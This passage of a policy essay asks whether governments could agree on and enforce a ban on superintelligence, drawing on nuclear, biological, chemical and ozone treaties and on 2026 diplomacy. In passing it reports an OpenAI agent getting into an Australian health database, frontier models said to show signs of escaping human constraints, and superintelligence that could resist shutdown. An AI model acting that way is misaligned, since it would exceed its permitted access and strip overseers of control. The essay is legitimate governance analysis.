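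The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy and can share in the technology for it. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

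UNODA counts 191 states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. While diplomats were working on the treaty, some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed countries within 20 years, but today there are nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build them.

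Iran's case shows the limits of IAEA inspections. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the agency's inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped complying.

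By September 2026 the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than a year, according to a statement by four Western governments (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The United States and Israel had meanwhile attacked some of the sites under inspection. On 9 September the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council again. Penalties were unlikely, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), because Russia and China can veto them and both had voted against the referral. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often raise this enforcement problem.

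The treaty remains in force, but its members can still agree on little else. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a joint statement. A major reason was a dispute between Iran and the United States over a sentence about Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

People often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI, but it let the leading countries keep the technology. A ban on frontier AI would require the United States and China to stop developing it, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan.

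Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit themselves. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. They then signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections, and went on testing underground for decades.

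Later treaties limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons on each side. The first START treaty, which took effect in 1994, let each country station inspectors permanently at some of the other's facilities. But Russia halted inspections under the newest of these treaties in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agreement between the United States and China could similarly break down over Taiwan, even if both were keeping to its terms.

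### Biological and chemical weapons

In July 1969 Britain presented a draft treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere, and that November the United States announced it was giving up its own. Britain's draft banned research on the weapons and provided for on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

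A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the plants could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the work. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992, under American pressure.

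American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence a false story that the US programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the story did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. If he is right, showing a rival that you have stopped is not always enough to make it stop too.

Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could produce them. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention "collapsed in bitter disagreement" in 2001, according to Scott's *Beefing up the Bio Weapons Convention*. The United States had objected that inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets. Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022.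 In August 2026 they were still negotiating what future discussions of it should cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last five days of these talks begin on 7 December.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 190 members, and SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes the norm against these weapons as strong but the institutions behind it as weak. No government admits to having a biological weapons programme. The norm probably discourages many countries from developing the weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union.

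The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its 193 members to declare and destroy their stocks, and an organisation modelled on the IAEA carries out inspections to check that they do. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the convention. This gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join, and the American association behind Responsible Care lobbied for the treaty.

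Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors later concluded that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues also relies on challenge inspections.

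The chemical ban has worked better than the biological one partly because of inspections. Countries also negotiated it as the Cold War was ending, when they trusted one another more. Chemical weapons are also of little use against a modern army with masks and protective suits. They were more useful to the Syrian government, which was fighting for survival against people who had neither.

### The ozone layer

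The most successful ban covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls.

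Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, so a ban does not always have to wait for proof. But the precaution was fairly cheap. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Members stopped trading in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their additional costs.

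Some companies broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using it because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Other countries can measure CFCs in the air from outside the country releasing them, but an illegal AI training run leaves no comparable evidence.

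### Editing the genes of future children

No worldwide treaty forbids human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way the child could pass on. Instead, national laws and scientific norms are the main restraints. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country expressly permitted it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made the practice a specific crime. For at least six years afterwards, nobody else announced such a birth. But he had gone ahead despite an existing norm against it, and the public learned of the experiment because he wanted to be famous for it.

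Few people have much to gain by following his example. Most parents who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, so a clinic that edited embryos would risk prison for a procedure that few families need. The norm against editing would be harder to maintain if editing became safe and could give children advantages that parents would pay for.

Biologists have also paused their own work. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until the following year, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. The biotechnology industry barely existed then, so no company lost a market because of the pause. An AI company that paused today would risk losing billions of dollars in sales.

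### How frontier AI compares

Research on arms control suggests asking how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one, and how widely armies and companies use it. If they use it widely, an inspector is likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the same Soviet rockets and launch sites served both the military and the space programme. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads, and the two countries agreed on limits they could check by satellite. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Neither country wanted the other to inspect its satellites, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989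 failed.

Daley places the computing behind frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is large and uses a lot of power, but it may serve ordinary customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. The table compares frontier AI with the earlier cases on six conditions.

| Condition | Evidence from earlier cases | Does frontier AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
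| Visible activity | Air samples exposed illegal CFCs; a defector had to expose the Soviet laboratories | Partly | Satellites can find large data centres but not small ones, and nobody can see a new algorithm |
| Few suppliers | A few companies made most CFCs; many countries can make biological weapons | Yes, for now | One company makes almost all the most advanced processors, though China is building its own industry |
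| Substitutes | Other chemicals replaced CFCs; embryo screening does much of what editing would | Partly | Existing models could stay in use, but nothing else offers what a more capable general model might |
| Little to gain by cheating | Chemical weapons do little against a modern army; the hydrogen bomb seemed too valuable to give up | No | Companies and armed forces both want more capable AI, and a lead might last |
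| Agreed harm | Scientists measured the ozone hole | No | Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is |
| Something in return | The NPT offers nuclear energy; the Montreal Protocol has a fund | Only on paper | Draft agreements promise access to AI for permitted uses |

The supply of chips is the best reason to think a ban could work, but this advantage may not last. Barnett warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and that companies keep publishing better ways to train a model across distant sites. Governments could therefore lose the ability to stop AI development before they agree that they should.

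The biggest obstacle to a ban is how much a country could gain by cheating. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could get safely ahead. If the winner of an AI race could stay ahead permanently, the leading country would have little reason to accept even monitoring, let alone a ban.

A government that believed nobody could control a superintelligence would see nothing to gain from winning the race to build one, so the incentive to cheat on a ban depends partly on whether governments agree about the harm. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Many people would consider a much smaller chance unacceptable. But most of the researchers put the chance lower, and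 all of them were guessing about systems that do not exist yet, whereas scientists could measure the ozone hole.

It would also be hard to offer countries enough in return for joining a ban. Wasil and colleagues suggest that members of an AI agreement could share safe applications, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy. That might persuade a country with no frontier developer, but it would do little for the United States or China, whose companies would give up the most. The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries change their factories, whereas a fund for AI would have to satisfy some of the richest companies in the world.

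### Do states ever give up a useful technology?

Supporters of a ban argue that existing restrictions show people can hold a technology back when they want to. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, makes this case by listing many things the United States already restricts, from new drugs and housing to nuclear power and hairdressing, though it describes many of these rules as excessive.

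Most of these examples are licensing requirements that one country can impose without anyone else's consent. Nuclear power is the best example because it is useful, yet American companies almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, partly because of regulation. But France built dozens of reactors in the following years, and China has built many since. A worldwide ban could not allow such exceptions.

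Governments have had more success banning weapons that nobody had yet deployed. They agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind people. A ban on superintelligence would have the same advantage, since no company would lose a product it already sells. Preventing an invention may also be easier than stopping its spread, because the first country to build something shows everyone else that it can be done. However, armies could manage without orbital bombs and blinding lasers because they had other weapons that served the same purposes.

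The pessimistic reading is that states give up only what they can do without. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These weapons were modern and expensive, but both countries kept missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. It is hard to find a case in which rival powers all gave up a technology that had no substitute and that each thought might decide their contest.

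This reading fits a ban on frontier AI better, at least while governments see AI mainly as a source of wealth and power. But a ban may still be possible. Governments agreed on a treaty only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and a serious accident could change their view of AI just as fast.

A ban on superintelligence might also have to work better than any earlier ban. Most people consider it a success that only nine states have nuclear weapons, because the forecast was 25 or more. But if a single superintelligence could escape human control, as supporters of a ban fear, even one violation would defeat the ban's purpose.

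These cases are not a representative sample. A technology that scientists or officials abandoned early has no industry and no victims, so few people remember it, and successful restraint may be more common than it looks. Governments also tend to sign the bans that require them to give up the least, which makes treaties look more powerful than they are. With six conditions and only a handful of cases, we can't work out how much each condition matters, so adding up the table's entries would not give a valid probability. Some cases may also be in the wrong column. Before the Soviet defector reached Britain in 1989, a researcher could reasonably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

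## Would governments agree to a ban?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has proposed banning frontier AI or superintelligence, and a worldwide ban would achieve little without both. Governments talk about the dangers far more than they used to. Speakers from 128 of 194 delegations raised AI at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But governments have mostly proposed standards, testing and sharing warnings, all of which would let development continue.

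### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026 France chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Four outsiders addressed the Council: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been expected, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), but no Chinese company was among the four.

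Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises three proposals by Amodei. The first is that countries start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second is that they build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying one another's commitments. The third is that they adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of serious incidents.

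Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Applied strictly, that rule might stop frontier development for years. Its effect would depend on who judged the evidence, and OpenAI does this itself under its own safety framework.

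Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Delangue wanted to require companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also called for more open-source AI to keep a few companies and countries from controlling the technology, though this would make a ban harder to verify.

The Associated Press, Reuters and Xinhua did not report anyone at the meeting asking for a ban on AI development. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons would forbid one use of AI, but not the development of more capable models. Both chief executives said they would slow their releases if they saw a threat, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the previous week or so.

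The governments disagreed with one another more than the speakers did. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the world must regulate it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also opposed any new structure for global governance.

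China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for cooperation but also warned against countries forming a technological "clique" and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not impose a ban that any of them opposed.

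### What the United States and China have agreed

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, but he has been more willing to deal with China directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, which was due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

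Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", so it is unclear what the two sides call their understanding. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for humans to stay in control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

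The most specific claim came a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

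| Date | Point | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet | What the dialogue can decide |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | Which incidents count |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | What they are |
| November | AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks | How anyone would check |
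| November | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

Nothing in the table limits what either country may build. The military understanding is also looser than the one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. "Military decisions" covers far more than nuclear launches, but a commander who approves a computer's list of targets would still count as involved in the decision.

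These steps may still lead to further agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, and within months they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. But the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments, and no AI incident has yet frightened Washington and Beijing as much.

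### What China wants

Chinese officials speak about the danger more readily than Trump does. In September the authorities released the third version of their AI safety framework, with an updated classification of risks. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

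The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

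The essay weakens the common argument that nobody in Beijing takes the risk seriously, but it is poor evidence that China would stop developing AI, because a journal can publish a warning without committing the government to anything. Fu told the Security Council to give equal weight to development and safety, and the planned laws would regulate Chinese AI companies rather than close them.

China's position in the race gives it reasons both to accept a ban and to distrust one. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If the race depends on computing power, China might gain from a limit that applied to everyone. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres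 that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would use a ban, and the inspectors and chip registers that came with it, for the same purpose as American export controls.

### The UN Secretary-General

On 23 November António Guterres called on countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). In September he had called for the "responsible pacing" of AI.

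Guterres asked for a binding treaty only on lethal autonomous weapons, not for a ban on frontier AI, and governments have not yet begun negotiating that treaty. He cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that had earned public trust, all of which governments license and inspect.

His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year deadline. The UN can supply evidence through its scientific panel and a meeting place through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it can't make the leading countries attend in good faith. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

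### Britain

Britain's Parliament has discussed a ban more fully than any other parliament. On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Philip Hunt asked the government in the House of Lords whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Five of the ten supported a moratorium or prohibition. Hunt, whom ControlAI had helped, argued that no country has an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. He also cited the British committee under Mary Warnock that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. This example shows that a country can regulate a technology before it exists, but it is less useful as a model for agreement between rivals because Britain could adopt the limit on its own.

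Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because she expected Trump to obstruct it. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, called a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on requiring companies by law to open their models for testing.

Nick Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would continue development in secret while the West held back. He said superintelligence would need far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be much easier to hide. Both claims are doubtful for a new frontier model, at least with today's algorithms. He was also objecting to a one-sided moratorium, while Hunt had asked for an international one.

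The minister, Liz Lloyd, did not commit the government to a moratorium or a new law. She said Britain's resilience depended on being competitive in AI.

The government has since become more vocal. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for global principles and standards, according to *Burnham* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. In a written answer on 27 November, a Foreign Office minister confirmed that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency but left the details until after the Miami summit. Three days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

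If nobody can control a superintelligence, as supporters of a ban believe, Burnham's principle would forbid building one. The government has not drawn that conclusion, and a company could also accept the principle by saying that its systems will be controllable. The principle is therefore easy to agree on, but agreement on it is little evidence of support for a ban.

### Smaller powers

On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that week's calls for restraint but wanted every country to go further, with licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement.

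He also wanted countries to shut companies out of their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements. This is one of the few ways a country without a frontier developer can influence one that has several. A group the size of the European Union could make non-compliance expensive. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also have leverage through the supply of chips, since a ban would need their cooperation. But each relies on American protection, trade or technology, so none is likely to use that leverage against Washington's wishes.

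Countries behind the frontier also fear that the leaders will write rules that keep them behind. Russia's UN mission said Western countries on the Security Council might impose a self-interested approach to entrench their superiority in AI, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia has its own motives for saying so, but this kind of concern predates AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, and other members still complain about it. A ban on AI development would invite the same complaint if it let American companies keep selling the best existing models while nobody else could train equally good ones.

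### Money and arms

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Under a ban on superintelligence, this money would not all be wasted, because companies could still use the buildings to run existing models. But they planned this spending expecting AI to keep advancing, and they would lobby hard against any treaty that stopped them from advancing it.

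Governments also have to think about people's savings. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index full of technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow the construction of data centres. If the prospect of slower construction can contribute to a fall like that, a president would expect a worse one on the day of signing a ban. The November fall could help a ban's supporters in the longer run, since companies that have already lost much of their value have less to lose from a treaty and less money to fight it.

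Military use of AI is a separate obstacle. Armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence and select targets, and a general-purpose model that is better at programming is probably also better at attacking an enemy's computers. A government can promise to keep humans involved in military decisions without giving up these capabilities, but if it signed a ban on frontier training, its weapons would rely on older models and it might not detect a rival's secret project in time.

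### What voters say

Polls suggest that the public is more willing to accept limits on AI than most governments are. Gallup ran one of the main American polls with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China. Two campaigning groups, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, commissioned others. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, asked people about a pause soon after the 2023 open letter.

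| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should advanced and superhuman AI develop? | 73% for robust regulation of advanced AI; 64% for no superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever |
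| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Should the law require proof of safety before release? Should it ban AI smarter than humans? | 87% for proof of safety, 60% for a ban |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |

Support falls as the proposal gets stricter, even among the same respondents. In the British poll, support was 27 points lower for a ban than for requiring proof of safety. In the Future of Life Institute's poll it dropped by only 9 points, but the 64 per cent includes people who would allow superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe, so fewer would support an unconditional ban.

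The lower figure for a pause may reflect the poll's timing and wording rather than a preference for bans. Rethink Priorities asked two years earlier, before most people had used a capable chatbot. YouGov's polls on the pause at about the same time found support of 58 to 61 per cent, depending on the wording.

None of the pollsters mentioned the jobs, savings or medical research that might be lost under a ban, or asked whether people would still want one if China refused to join. Gallup did mention slower development and still found a large majority for rules, so its result is the most convincing of the four. All the polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they may understate today's concern. But politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and a person can favour a ban in a survey without basing their vote on it.

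### Will a great power bind itself?

The American free-market think tank R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that calls for bans and pauses are largely futile because no major power will "preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries advance, openly or in secret. R Street accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses of AI. It wants the United States to keep talking to other countries while matching every capability its adversaries have.

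Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that all governments should in principle be able to agree to a ban, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He contrasts superintelligence, which could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, with nuclear weapons, which their owners control. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition.

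R Street's claim is too strong as a general rule. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and in 1987 it agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. The claim is also about acting first, which a ban that took effect everywhere at once would not require. But the claim is much harder to rebut when a technology might decide the contest between two powers, as it seemed the hydrogen bomb might.

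Browne's conclusion follows if governments accept that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and developers say they can make such systems safe. A government might also accept that there is a risk but think it small enough to take.

Whether a government prefers a ban can depend on how likely it thinks it is to win the race. Suppose it values a working ban at 0, winning at 1, losing at −1, and a loss of control, which would hurt everybody, at −10. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning, the possible gain and loss cancel out, and any risk of losing control makes the ban better. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance, racing is better unless the risk of losing control exceeds about 7 per cent. At a 70 per cent chance, the threshold is about 4 per cent.

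On these numbers, the government that is ahead is the hardest to persuade, and Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot". An agreement can also fail if both governments are overconfident, since each may believe it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A government that preferred a ban would still have to trust that it would work, and verification remains weak for small training runs and research.

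R Street is therefore the better guide to what governments will do in the next year or two, but its argument depends on them continuing to see AI mainly as something to compete for. Browne better explains what could change their minds, because his argument gets stronger as evidence of uncontrollable AI accumulates.

### What would shift the odds

A serious accident would probably have the most influence on whether governments agree to a ban. The attack on Hugging Face led to speeches and a hotline, but nobody died. An incident that killed people or shut down a national power grid would put far more pressure on governments, especially if investigators could show that the AI had acted against its developer's instructions. If they could not, each country might blame the other's hackers and speed up its own AI development.

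Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor might take a different view of a ban. A treaty would still need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it would have to win over many members of both parties. An executive agreement would avoid that vote, but a later president could abandon it.

If Chinese developers caught up with American ones, American leaders would have less reason to expect victory and more reason to consider a joint limit. If chip controls left China much further behind, the US government would probably become less interested in a ban and the Chinese government more interested.

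Cooperation on something smaller would also help. If a real warning came through the incident channel and both governments acted on it, or if inspectors from the two countries tested a way to check a data centre, officials would have evidence about each other's honesty rather than guesses. Britain's G20 presidency and Guterres' deadline both fall in 2027, and either could be an occasion for the two governments to start.

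## What would enforcing a ban take, and what harm could it do?

Governments that agreed on a ban would still have to deal with companies that broke it and countries that refused to join. They could begin with prosecutions and trade controls, but a determined country might ignore everything short of force. A ban could also do harm even if everyone obeyed it, for example by delaying new medicines.

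### From prosecution to military force

A government can prosecute a company on its own territory, and both the American and British bills provide for long prison sentences. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, is fairly optimistic about this kind of domestic enforcement in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. Governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and a law usually deters most people if the authorities seriously try to enforce it. Illegal AI would be more profitable than illegal weapons research, but a frontier developer would struggle to hide its staff and data centres from its own government.

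The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a draft treaty that would give reluctant countries a reason to join. Under *Article I*, only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, or the factories that make such chips. A country that stayed out would also lose the chips it needed for permitted uses. The threat would work best on countries that import all their chips, so it would put less pressure on China than on most others.

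MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lists sanctions and asset restrictions among the steps members might take. Scher and colleagues would keep a country subject to such "Protective Actions" even after it withdrew, if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence. They cite the precedent of North Korea, which the UN Security Council sanctioned for its 2006 nuclear test even though it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So a country can't always escape penalties by leaving a treaty, though North Korea kept its bombs despite the sanctions.

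If sanctions fail, members could destroy the equipment. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses this as one way to deal with violators. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country is determined to press ahead, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They want members to say so clearly in advance, so that nobody miscalculates. They also expect force to be rare, because even a government that doubted the danger would fear a coalition of major powers.

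Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. It is a mixed precedent because, more than a year later, the IAEA still could not check Iran's highly enriched uranium. An attack can destroy equipment but also end the inspections that would show what is left.

The draft treaty tries to keep such attacks limited. Under *Article XII*, an attacker would have to stop once it decided that the threat had passed, the target gave up or destroyed its chips, or the treaty's inspectorate certified that the illegal work had ended. Other members could not retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation. But a country that had never joined the treaty would not have promised this, and it might have nuclear weapons.

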